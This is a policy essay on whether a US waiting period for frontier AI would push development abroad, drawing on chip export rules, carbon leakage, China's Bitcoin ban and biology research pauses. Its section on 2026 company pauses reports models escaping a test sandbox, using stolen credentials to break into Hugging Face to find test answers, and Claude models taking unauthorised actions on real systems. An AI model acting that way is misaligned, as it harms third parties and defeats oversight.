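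Nobody has published a reliable total for how much compute Chinese companies rent abroad, but individual deals are large. The Financial Times found that Nscale, a British AI compute rental company, has about $3 billion of leasing deals with Chinese customers, including ByteDance and Tencent. Tencent is due to get access to 6,000 GB300 chips in Indonesia, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026), which summarises the newspaper's report. In Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, contracted data centre capacity rose from under 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2.3 gigawatts, though Chinese companies account for only some of that. Moonshot was also reportedly looking for Nvidia chips in Europe (Hess, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*).

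An American developer could use the same method, but it would be moving from the country with the largest number of advanced chips to places with far fewer. Tencent's 6,000 chips are a big order for overseas rental, but only about 6% of the number at Abilene. Money would be less of a problem than supply. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) gives a late-November price of $7.19 an hour for one of Nvidia's B300 chips. At that rate, renting 100,000 of them for 90 days would cost about $1.6 billion, if that many were available.

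### The American rule on remote access

On 19 November 2026 the United States closed much of the route that Chinese developers had been using. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the new rule, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, issued it. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions by computing remotely in third countries.

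A supplier now needs a licence to provide advanced chips for any data centre in the world if it knows the data centre will provide more than a set amount of compute to companies headquartered in China or a few other countries. The rule also covers companies elsewhere whose ultimate parent is in one of those countries. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of a chip's speed. Nvidia's H100, its leading chip in 2023, scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. Sites that operate as one linked system count together. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

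Some uses are exempt, including the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use. Enforcement will also be hard, because a customer can hide behind a shell company. But the United States has some leverage over the host countries. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a country that tolerates evasion could face import restrictions or new licence requirements.

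Chinese developers expected the rule to matter. A week before it took effect, they were hurrying to reserve Nvidia capacity outside China, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). People familiar with Moonshot's plans said the company usually leaves six months between major releases and expects this to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. If the time between releases depends mainly on compute, that would mean Moonshot gets about half or more of its training compute from abroad.

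That estimate needs some caution because it comes from anonymous sources, a company that wants a softer rule has reason to stress the damage, and a licence requirement might not cut off access entirely. Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, is already late with its next flagship model, but The Business Times attributes this partly to American companies getting better at preventing distillation. The new rule could delay the model further, to the first quarter of 2027 or later. Z.AI has also released an upgrade built on a model a quarter of the size, which it says performs as well as much larger ones, so developers can partly make up for missing chips.

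The episode makes it hard to argue that training has to happen where the developer is, but it also gives the United States a working example of a rule that reaches computers in other countries. That rule took effect 120 days after Kratsios's accusation, which is longer than an entire 60 to 90 day waiting period. If Congress planned to close the overseas route only after a developer used it, the first developer to try would probably avoid the wait.

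The rule may even have made relocation slightly easier for American developers. Asian data centres soon approached American customers to replace Chinese demand, and the rental price of a B300 fell 7% between the end of October and late November. It's too early to say how much of the drop came from the rule, but some of the foreign capacity that Chinese developers lose will be available to their American competitors.

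### Place, company and market

Congress could apply a waiting period based on where a developer trains a model, which company trains it, or where the company sells it. Moving training abroad would avoid only a rule based on training location.

If a law barred anyone from using a new model for AI research in an American data centre for 60 days, a company in San Francisco could copy the model to rented servers in Johor and continue its work there, with its researchers still in California. If the law instead applied to American developers wherever their servers were, using servers in Johor would not avoid the wait. The company would have to move its headquarters and ownership abroad, and if the law also covered work by people in the United States, most of its researchers would have to move too.

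American export law already attaches duties to companies and people in this way. BIS (2026) confirmed in late May that suppliers need a licence to provide advanced chips to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, even if the chips are going to another country. Since October 2022, American citizens and permanent residents have also needed a licence to help with certain advanced chip-making in China, wherever they live.

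A rule about sales can also cover companies with no American owner, staff or servers. Congress could let a developer sell AI services in the United States only if it had observed the waiting period everywhere it operates. A developer that moved abroad would then have to choose between skipping the waiting period and keeping its American customers. Chinese developers that wanted to sell in the United States would face the same choice.

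Companies sometimes follow a strict local rule worldwide without any such condition, because one product is cheaper to make than two. In *A California Effect For Artificial Intelligence*, Josephson asks when this would happen with California AI rules. Following the legal scholar Anu Bradford, he lists five conditions: a large market, a government able to enforce the rule, the political will for strict standards, a regulated activity that can't easily move away, and a product that is expensive to split into versions. He thinks a rule about training data would probably spread (about 80%), because a developer can hardly tell which data comes from Californians. He gives the same probability for rules based on how risky a use of AI is, like those the EU was then proposing.

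He puts the chance at only about 20% for safety requirements that start above a certain amount of training compute. One of his reasons was that the public didn't seem to want such rules, which looks dated because he was using data from 2022. His other reason, which still holds, is that a company can save a copy of its model partway through training, before it crosses the threshold, then sell that copy in California and the finished model everywhere else.

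The same reasoning suggests that few developers would apply a wait before release outside the country that requires it, because a company can hold a model back in one market for 60 days and launch it everywhere else on the first day. A wait before research use is much harder to confine to one market. Once a developer has used model B to help design model C, it can't offer Americans a version of C designed without B unless it runs a second research programme. So if access to the American market depended on observing the research wait, most developers would probably observe it everywhere.

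A ban on sales has limits as a remedy. It does little to a developer that publishes its model's parameters for anyone to download. It might not deter a company that expected its next model to be worth more than all its American revenue, which is exactly the kind of company a waiting period is meant to slow. Regulators would also have to find out what a developer had done in a rented data centre abroad.

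### What developers have threatened and done

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold treat AI regulation as a game played in turns. A government makes a rule, and companies either comply with it or evade it. The government then decides whether to tolerate the evasion or extend its rule beyond its borders, and companies that still find the rule too costly can leave the market. Training in Johor would be evasion, and the government's response would be a rule that applies to the company wherever it trains. The possibility of leaving also gives companies influence before any rule exists, because they can play countries off against each other.

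This makes developers' threats to leave hard to interpret. In May 2023 Altman said that OpenAI would try to comply with the EU's draft AI Act but would stop operating in Europe if it couldn't. Within days he said the company had no plans to leave. In August 2024 OpenAI warned that SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest models, could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the bill, replied that it applied to any company doing business in California, so a developer couldn't avoid it by moving its headquarters. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, so OpenAI's warning was never tested. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic still have their headquarters in San Francisco, but SB 53 is so easy to comply with that their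 staying is weak evidence of how they would respond to a stricter law.

Companies have responded to foreign regulation by withholding products. Lancieri and colleagues point out that Google and Meta left China because they would not follow its censorship laws, and that Meta and Apple have postponed or skipped European launches of their newest AI models, citing legal uncertainty. These companies gave up some foreign customers but kept their research at home. An American developer escaping an American law would have to move its research abroad, which is more disruptive, so these cases provide little evidence about how many would try.

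Other countries might also invite developers to move. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, argues that governments compete to lead in AI and use their rules to promote national interests. A waiting period in the United States would let other governments offer developers a place to train without one. Austria has reportedly suggested that the EU try to attract Anthropic, but the company would have very little computing power to train on there. All of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less than the single site that Amazon and Anthropic have in New Carlisle, Indiana. Anthropic is also unlikely to move to avoid a waiting period, since its chief executive is asking for one.

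### If progress comes from many smaller runs

A single huge training run is hard to move because it needs so many chips in one place. But developers also learn from many smaller experiments, which test ideas before they are used in a big run. If most progress comes from these experiments, moving abroad is easier, because the chips don't all have to be in one place and a developer can rent a few hundred in each of several countries. Tencent's 6,000 chips in Indonesia would be far too few to replace Abilene, but they could run 60 experiments at once with 100 chips each.

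Rules that depend on size also become easier to avoid. A law that applies only to training runs above a certain amount of compute would miss small experiments. The remote-access rule might have the same weakness. It adds up compute only within a single data centre or linked ones, so a customer might stay under the limit by using several unconnected sites.

Total compute still matters, because thousands of small experiments can use as many chips as one large run, and so can the AI models that increasingly design and carry them out. About three quarters of the world's AI compute is in the United States, so a large developer could probably move only part of its research abroad at short notice, and the rest would still have to wait.

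Amodei's proposal targets this kind of research, so whether the rule applies to a place or to a company matters even more than it would for a rule about large training runs. A researcher in California can send instructions to a model in Malaysia as easily as to one in Oregon. A rule that binds the company would cover both, but violations would be hard to spot from outside because this work needs no new building and doesn't sharply increase any one site's power demand. Regulators would have to rely mostly on the developer's records and on employees willing to report violations.

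## Did other restricted activities move abroad?

No country has imposed a waiting period on frontier AI, so nobody can measure how much work it would push elsewhere. But governments have restricted other activities that other countries did not, and in some cases researchers measured how much moved. The most useful cases are carbon pricing, China's ban on Bitcoin mining, and American limits on funding for two kinds of biological research. The results range from almost no activity moving abroad to nearly all of the lost activity being replaced there.

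### Carbon pricing

The leakage rate comes from climate economics, where it measures emissions instead of AI progress. Under the EU's emissions trading system, which began in 2005, power stations and factories need an allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. The EU limits the number of allowances, so they have a price. If a German steelmaker loses sales to a foreign one that pays nothing for its emissions, the foreign steelmaker's extra emissions offset part of Europe's cut.

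Economists have mostly estimated leakage with models. Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026), in *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, reviewed 64 studies of such systems worldwide. In the 25 modelling studies with comparable figures, predicted leakage ranged from −8% to 90% and averaged 27%. (A negative rate means emissions elsewhere fall too, for instance because cleaner technology spreads.) If AI development leaked at the average rate, a unilateral waiting period would still reduce danger unless each unit of work added elsewhere was almost four times as dangerous as a unit prevented at home.

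Predicted leakage also depends heavily on who takes part. It falls by nearly 5 percentage points for every extra 10% of world emissions that a scheme covers. In one model that Chen and colleagues cite, leakage from lost competitiveness drops from 28% to 3% if China joins the EU's efforts.

Researchers who looked at what happened afterwards found much less leakage through trade. When Chen and colleagues pooled the measured effects on international trade, the result was close to zero and not statistically significant. Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues studied 1,122 multinationals from 2007 to 2014, including 261 under the EU system. These companies should find it easiest to shift production because they already operate in several regions, but the researchers found no evidence that they had moved emissions out of Europe, even among energy-intensive companies.

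The gap exists partly because the EU gave vulnerable industries many of their allowances free in the years most of these studies cover. Transport costs, which most models leave out, also protect local producers of heavy goods such as cement. And much of the capital is sunk, so a company that has already paid for a blast furnace will usually keep using it as long as sales cover the running costs.

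But the measurements miss some of the leakage, so they don't prove the models wrong. If Europe burns less coal, the world price of coal falls and other countries burn more. Comparing companies can't detect this effect. *Revisiting Carbon Leakage*, an International Monetary Fund working paper by Misch and Wingender (2021), still described the leakage rate as subject to significant uncertainty.

Sunk capital discourages companies from moving existing factories, but it doesn't stop them from building new ones elsewhere. Chen and colleagues found significant leakage in investment, which was stronger in industries that need less heavy equipment. In China's regional pilot schemes, companies shifted investment within about three years, although the carbon price averaged only $5 a tonne. A lasting AI rule would probably also affect where companies build new data centres well before it led them to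 leave existing ones.

Electricity generation can shift between places more easily than the production of goods, because a kilowatt-hour is the same whoever generates it and the power lines already exist. When several north-eastern American states put a price on carbon from their power stations, existing gas plants in neighbouring states generated more. The pooled estimate of leakage for electricity is much larger than the one for goods, though it is not statistically significant. In one model, leakage from California's scheme was 45%.

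Governments can reduce leakage with a border adjustment, which charges importers roughly what domestic producers pay for carbon. Suppose making a tonne of steel releases two tonnes of carbon dioxide, and EU allowances cost €80 per tonne of carbon dioxide. The importer pays €160 per tonne of steel, less any carbon price the producer has already paid at home. A steelmaker that leaves Europe then gains no carbon-cost advantage on the steel it sells there.

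Branger and Quirion pooled 25 modelling studies in *Would Border Carbon Adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses* and found that border adjustment lowers predicted leakage by 6 percentage points, other things being equal. Chen and colleagues estimate a reduction of about 8 points. Some leakage remains, partly because border adjustment does not address cheaper fuel on world markets.

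The AI equivalent would be to make access to the American market depend on observing the waiting period. This would be harder to run than a carbon charge because officials can't tell from a finished model how long its developer waited, whereas they can estimate the emissions from making a tonne of steel.

### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin mining is the closest case to AI because it relies on computing hardware. Miners run specialised machines that make trillions of guesses a second, and whoever finds a valid answer earns new bitcoins. The network's total guessing speed is its hashrate, which miners now measure in exahashes (billions of billions of guesses) per second. China did more Bitcoin mining than any other country until its government banned it in mid-2021.

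| Share of world hashrate | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46% | 0% | 21.1% | 12.2% |
| United States | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% | 36.7% |
| Kazakhstan | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% | about 1.6% |
| Russia | 6.8% | 11.2% | 4.7% | 17.2% |

The first three columns come from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which collects location data from mining pools (groups of miners who share their rewards). The 2026 figures come from *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026), published by a mining services company that makes its own estimates. Because the two sources differ, small differences between the last two columns mean little.

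The ban had an immediate effect. World hashrate fell 38% in June 2021 (Rauchs, *Geographic shift*, 2021). It reached its lowest point on 27 June and had almost recovered by 21 December (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, *Bitcoin mining*, 2022). It set a new record in February 2022.

The true leakage rate was probably lower than the nearly 100% in six months that the recovery implies. The network might have grown anyway, and some of the recovery took place in China, which makes it evasion rather than leakage. Some of the shift also came before the ban. Rauchs (2021), in *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus*, found that China's share had already fallen from 75.5% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021.

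Still, Bitcoin's design makes high leakage likely. The network pays out a roughly fixed number of new bitcoins a day, however many machines are running. When Chinese miners switched off, everyone else's share of the reward went up, so miners elsewhere could profit by adding machines until they had replaced the missing ones.

Many Chinese miners seem never to have stopped. China's reported share of global mining was zero in July and August 2021, then 22.3% in September. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance doubts that anyone could have found or built so many hidden sites in a month. It thinks miners more likely kept operating and at first hid their location by routing their connections through other countries. They used off-grid electricity and spread their machines over many small sites.

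The ban has not ended mining in China. A Reuters report carried by GulfBase (2025) put China's share at 14% in October 2025 and said that miners were taking advantage of cheap power and a data centre boom in some provinces. By mid-2026 the share was slightly lower, but Chinese miners were running about three times as much computing power as in January 2022. Newer machines are faster, so the number of machines need not have tripled.

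A mining machine is much easier to move than an AI training cluster. Each machine works alone, so an owner can ship a few hundred to any warehouse with cheap power and an ordinary internet connection. A large training run needs a purpose-built site with fast links between its chips. Many Chinese miners already moved their machines from Xinjiang to Sichuan every year for cheap hydropower in the rainy season. In 2020, Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 15% to 61% over that season. Mining machines can also shut down at once when power is short, which an executive quoted by Philpot says AI sites cannot yet do.

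The destination also matters. The United States gained more of the network than any other country, helped by cheap electricity and available hosting space. Kazakhstan also took in many miners, but power cuts and an internet shutdown soon forced some of them offline, and the government raised their taxes. An American waiting period would instead push AI work out of the country with the most sites.

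Small AI experiments are more like mining, so if most progress comes from them, China's trouble with covert miners is a fair warning.

### Limits on stem cell funding

On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research to cell lines that already existed. Embryonic stem cells can develop into any type of cell in the body. Research with private or state money remained legal, and the restriction lasted until March 2009.

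*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) counted, by country, the later papers that cited the field's founding papers. For comparison, it did the same for RNA interference, a way of switching genes off that scientists discovered at about the same time and that the policy did not affect. American output after 2001 was 35 to 40% below what the comparison predicted. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and the United States recovered between 2004 and 2007. Researchers at elite universities recovered almost completely, apparently by finding other money, and the shortfall was smaller for papers written with foreign partners than for purely American ones.

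Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, counted all 1,847 papers they could find in the field up to 2010. Americans contributed to 34% of them, the same as their share of papers on RNA interference. They concluded that the policy had no significant effect on total American output. The two results differ less than they appear to, since both studies show an early lag followed by a recovery, and the second covers more of the years after states began funding the research. States provided $250 million in 2007 alone, and the work became concentrated in a few of them, above all California.

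The policy did change some of the work. The United States fell behind in creating new cell lines, which the restriction targeted. American stem cell scientists also worked with partners in permissive countries 3.9 times as often as with partners in restrictive countries, compared with 1.5 times in the two comparison fields.

Countries with tighter rules did much worse. Ten of them, including Germany and Japan, produced only 11% of embryonic stem cell papers, against 25 to 28% in the comparison fields. Permissive countries had a larger share than usual. That looks like research moving abroad, but their share would also rise if German scientists stopped publishing and nobody else did any more work. Some better evidence comes from interviews that Vakili and colleagues cite, in which scientists in China, India and Brazil called the field a strategic opportunity because countries such as the United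 States were holding back.

It is less clear how many scientists left. *Research policy and the mobility of US stem cell scientists* (Levine 2006) compared stem cell researchers with other medical researchers. Capitol Weekly reported that the stem cell researchers were 5.3 times as likely to have had a job offer from abroad in the past year. But these were offers, not moves, and many of the scientists were considering California, where voters had approved $3 billion for the field. A later study, *Science policy and the geographic preferences of stem cell scientists*, found that permissive rules helped predict which countries scientists preferred. China's appeal to American scientists was largely limited to members of the Chinese diaspora.

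The American policy is probably too mild to be a good guide to AI. It withdrew one source of money but left scientists free to find another. Private companies already fund frontier AI, and a compulsory wait would apply to them whatever the source of funding. The restrictive countries are a better comparison, and their scientists fell behind and did not catch up.

### The pause on gain-of-function research

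Gain-of-function experiments give a virus new abilities, such as spreading more easily between mammals, often to learn which natural mutations to watch for. In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the White House paused new funding for experiments that it expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It also asked scientists already doing such work to stop voluntarily. The pause halted 21 projects, but the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, later exempted ten of them. In December 2017 the government lifted the pause and began reviewing risky proposals individually.

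Nobody seems to have measured how much of this work moved abroad, and with so few projects it would be hard to tell. In the best-known work that continued elsewhere, scientists at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China combined parts of different bat coronaviruses and published the results in 2017. This is poor evidence of leakage, because the project began before the pause and American money paid for part of it, the NIH having decided that the pause did not cover these experiments. Critics still dispute that decision, and a similar dispute could arise over which AI models have "significantly greater capabilities" under Amodei's proposal.

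An earlier pause is in some ways more relevant. In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers from several countries announced that they would stop experiments on the transmissibility of H5N1 bird flu for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. The leading laboratories all took part, so the work had few other places to go. Frontier AI also depends on a small number of organisations, although they have far more money at stake than the flu researchers did.

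### What makes leakage high

Leakage was highest where owners could move their equipment easily, where the product was the same wherever it came from, and where the government had no control over the market.

| Activity | Ease of moving | Same product elsewhere? | Government's control over the market | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European heavy industry | Hard for old plants, easier for new investment | Often | Considerable, at the border | Little trade leakage, some investment leakage |
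| Electricity in American states | No move needed | Yes | Weak | Probably substantial leakage |
| Bitcoin mining | Easy | Yes | None | Almost full recovery in six months |
| American stem cell research | Moderate | Not quite | Weak, since other funders could pay | Early fall, then recovery |
| Gain-of-function research | Hard | Not quite | Partial, through grants | Unknown |

Large AI training runs are closer to heavy industry than to Bitcoin mining in how easily they can move. But the electricity case shows that work can shift elsewhere without anyone relocating, as long as someone else has spare capacity. A national rule in the United States would leave little spare capacity outside its reach, because most of the world's AI compute is there. A company that waited alone would be in a weaker position, because its American rivals have plenty of chips.

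Whether AI counts as an identical product depends on the type of wait. For many everyday tasks, customers can easily switch between leading models, so a developer that delays a release may quickly lose business. A developer that waits before using a model in its own research gives up only internal progress, which customers can't buy elsewhere. Its rivals don't benefit as directly as Bitcoin miners do when another miner switches off and they receive its earnings.

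The United States also has far more control over AI than China had over Bitcoin. China couldn't stop miners in Kazakhstan from earning bitcoin, whereas the United States can influence AI developers abroad through export licences and access to its own market. It has the least control over Chinese developers who already have chips and sell mainly in China.

If a developer left its chips idle, chip rents could fall, much as coal prices did, and rivals could then afford more computing. Amodei's rule would mostly avoid this because it keeps the chips in use.

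None of these activities rewards finishing first as much as AI developers expect AI to. A foreign steelmaker, for example, doesn't work faster in the hope of permanently winning the whole market. So the four cases are a reasonable guide to relocation and substitution but provide little evidence about a race response. The closest example of one is the scientists who saw an opportunity in stem cells.

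A single 90-day waiting period would end before most responses of this kind had begun. Bitcoin miners moved faster than anyone else in these cases, but the network took almost six months to recover, about twice as long as the wait. American states took about four years to start replacing federal stem cell funding.

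## What happens when one developer waits and its domestic rivals do not?

AI companies often say they can't slow down alone because their rivals would carry on. Even so, OpenAI and Anthropic each held back part of their work in 2026, which provides a little evidence about what a developer loses by waiting.

### The companies' case against going first

In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (4 June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote that slowing AI down would probably be good if it worked, but that everyone could end up less safe if it only let the least cautious developers catch up. A single laboratory could pause immediately, they wrote, but this "accomplishes much less" than a joint pause. It would change who was in front without starting the wider deliberation they thought was missing. They expected Anthropic to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably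 did the same.

A leading developer that pauses loses its place only if the pause lasts longer than its lead. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage from Amodei's November essay in which he says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. So Favaro and Clark have a good argument against an open-ended pause by one company, but a weaker one against a wait of a few weeks.

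OpenAI had given a different reason the day before. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), it argued that decisions about the pace of AI should not rest with "any one lab, company, or special interest group" and that democratic governments must set the rules. This argument is about who has the right to decide, and it would apply even if waiting had no downside. It's hard to see how it counts against a company that slows only its own work.

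On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which Mowshowitz reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026). The signatories wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", and that the world lacks the tools to pace the whole frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

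The statement had 1,224 signatures a day later, and 1,324 by the time the software developer Simon Willison counted them. Mowshowitz quotes a tally, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, in which about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's had signed. Those shares are small, but the signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies.

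The companies that stayed away matter more to the objection, because a careful company worries about the rivals that keep going. Mowshowitz noted that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was conspicuously missing. Semafor's *OpenAI, Anthropic back calls for US to pace tech development* reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, publicly disagreed with pacing, arguing that superintelligence shouldn't be restricted to a few institutions. Musk came round in September, writing that "Dario is right".

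Some critics think the companies make too much of the objection. *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic's June essay ignores many other effects a pause by one company could have. One such effect might be to make rivals more careful. Amodei writes that he tries to encourage this by asking new employees who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

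That is his account of his own company, but there is a documented example from September. Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, whatever its competitors did. Within days Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow, according to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. However, outside evaluators slow a company only a little, so the example doesn't show that a rival would copy a wait, which would slow it much more.

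The companies' argument also depends on the length of the wait. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, supposes that things have about an 80% chance of going well if a company like Anthropic builds the most powerful AI quickly, and a 60% chance if a rival does. Stopping for good then looks like a mistake, because it exchanges an 80% chance for a 60% one. But a short wait that raised the careful company's chance from 80% to 82% would be worthwhile as long as it added less than about a 9% chance of a rival overtaking the company.

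### Sacks's dare

On the night of 12 September, after Amodei, Musk, Altman and Hassabis had all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for a law. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that their endorsements were "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season trick (Berkowitz 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Regulatory capture is when companies bend regulation to serve themselves, for example by getting rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow.

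Sacks is right that the companies are free to slow down. Altman more or less agreed, saying OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation before addressing safety. But refusing to go first doesn't prove a company is insincere. A factory owner can honestly want a law against pollution and still not want to be the only one paying for filters.

Whether the charge of regulatory capture is fair depends on what the law requires. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports Amodei's reply in an earlier round of the same quarrel, in August, that Anthropic tries very hard to make proposals that slow down frontier companies. A waiting period fits that description fairly well, because it slows whoever has the strongest models. Testing and paperwork are more likely to favour big companies, since a small one has to spread the cost over fewer customers.

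In November, Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait on its own, much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to impose on everyone. The shorter wait may roughly indicate how long Anthropic thinks it can delay when its rivals do not, though the company calls the wait an experiment and might lengthen it.

### Competitor clauses

Both companies had written their worry about rivals into their safety policies before Amodei proposed a waiting period. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is its policy for models that could cause severe harm, and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the framework was still the foundation of its approach. OpenAI wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which introduced the current version, that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

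OpenAI attached four conditions to the clause. It would have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge that it was making an adjustment, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. The clause applies when a rival releases something dangerous, so a rival that only trained its next model faster would not trigger it.

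The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes how the company replaced this system in February 2026. Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, reports Anthropic's explanation that if one developer paused while others moved ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has a separate appendix for commitments related to competitors.

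Outsiders disagreed about how much of a change this was. One participant in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong discussion, quotes an earlier promise to delay deployment or development "if needed", and argues that it would be odd if this had secretly meant "unless other groups are not also delaying". The same text warned that patchy enforcement could put responsible developers at a disadvantage, so its author had evidently seen the problem, but a reader could easily have taken the promise as unconditional.

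Clauses like these resemble the simple rule in Fudenberg and Koh's model, under which each firm paces as long as the other does. Having more than two companies adds a difficulty. If one company out of five drops its safeguards, the other four can all cite it as a reason to loosen theirs, even though most of their competitors are still being careful. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the offender limits how far it could loosen its safeguards, but that limit still depends on how far the offender goes.

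### What happened when companies held back

Developers held back models or training several times in 2026, for quite different reasons.

| Hold | Length | Cause | What the closest rival was doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic suspends its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, early summer | Several weeks | Government export controls | OpenAI was preparing GPT-5.6, and officials delayed its full release too |
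| OpenAI pauses some training, after a July incident | Two weeks | Its models broke into another company's systems | Anthropic paused part of its own training, probably at an overlapping time |
| Anthropic pauses its riskier reinforcement learning, summer | Several weeks | Its models took unauthorised actions on real systems | OpenAI paused some training, probably at an overlapping time |
| Anthropic keeps each new frontier model out of capabilities research, announced in November | 14 days per model | Its own choice | Too early to say |
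| Anthropic delays pretraining of its next model, November to January | At least six weeks | Its own choice | Too early to say |

The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 comes closest to a test of lost customers, because people were already using the models. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Anthropic suspended both models entirely to comply with export controls and later restored access. Officials decided that GPT-5.6 had similar capabilities to those that had led to the restrictions on Anthropic, and they made OpenAI delay the full release and divide it into restricted tiers. OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival, therefore had much less chance to win Anthropic's customers than if Anthropic had withdrawn its models by choice.

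OpenAI paused some aspects of training for two weeks after two of its models broke into Hugging Face's systems (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). The newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research prototype had escaped from a closed test environment, reached the internet, and used stolen credentials to get in. They were looking for the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. OpenAI also deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it. The company said it had never meant to release the prototype and that the incident involved no model planned for upcoming release, so shelving the prototype took nothing away from customers.

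On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents of its own in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and on 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported another, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In response, Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the pause covered only the higher-risk environments used for reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model learns by trial and error, and that Anthropic had resumed most of this training by 1 September. Anthropic also stopped outside cybersecurity tests of models it had not yet released.

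The two waits that Anthropic announced on 30 November are different because no incident forced them. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company will now wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it to improve the capabilities of later ones. Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. The company would extend this delay if necessary.

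If Anthropic were three months ahead of OpenAI, a six-week wait would equal nearly half of its lead. Anthropic would probably lose much less than that, because its other research would continue. In Lifland's modelling, the wait delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether such a wait is real. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would now use its chips for later stages of training, as it would have anyway. Another reader replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Dearnaley pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving its models' abilities to safety work, which is harder to explain as part of the normal cycle. The embedded evaluators might eventually settle the question.

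### Customers, revenue and rank

None of the companies seems to have published figures for customers or revenue lost during a hold. Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission, but he gives no figures. Nolan mentions the risk of customers defecting to a competitor with more capable models but doesn't report that any did.

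Anthropic's shares rose about 8%, to $98.85, in early trading after Amodei announced the two November waits, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. They had fallen below their initial price of $83 the week before. If investors had expected Anthropic to lose its position by waiting, they would more likely have sold. But a single morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have liked something else in Amodei's essay, such as the prospect of a law that would slow Anthropic's rivals too.

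OpenAI may have lost more by waiting. In September, Altman said that the company would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and would do it better as a private company. Anthropic listed its shares in November. If safety work was the reason for OpenAI's delay, its caution gave a domestic rival earlier access to public investors, which is a small case of substitution. But companies put off share sales for many reasons, and the safety explanation is the one that reflects best on OpenAI.

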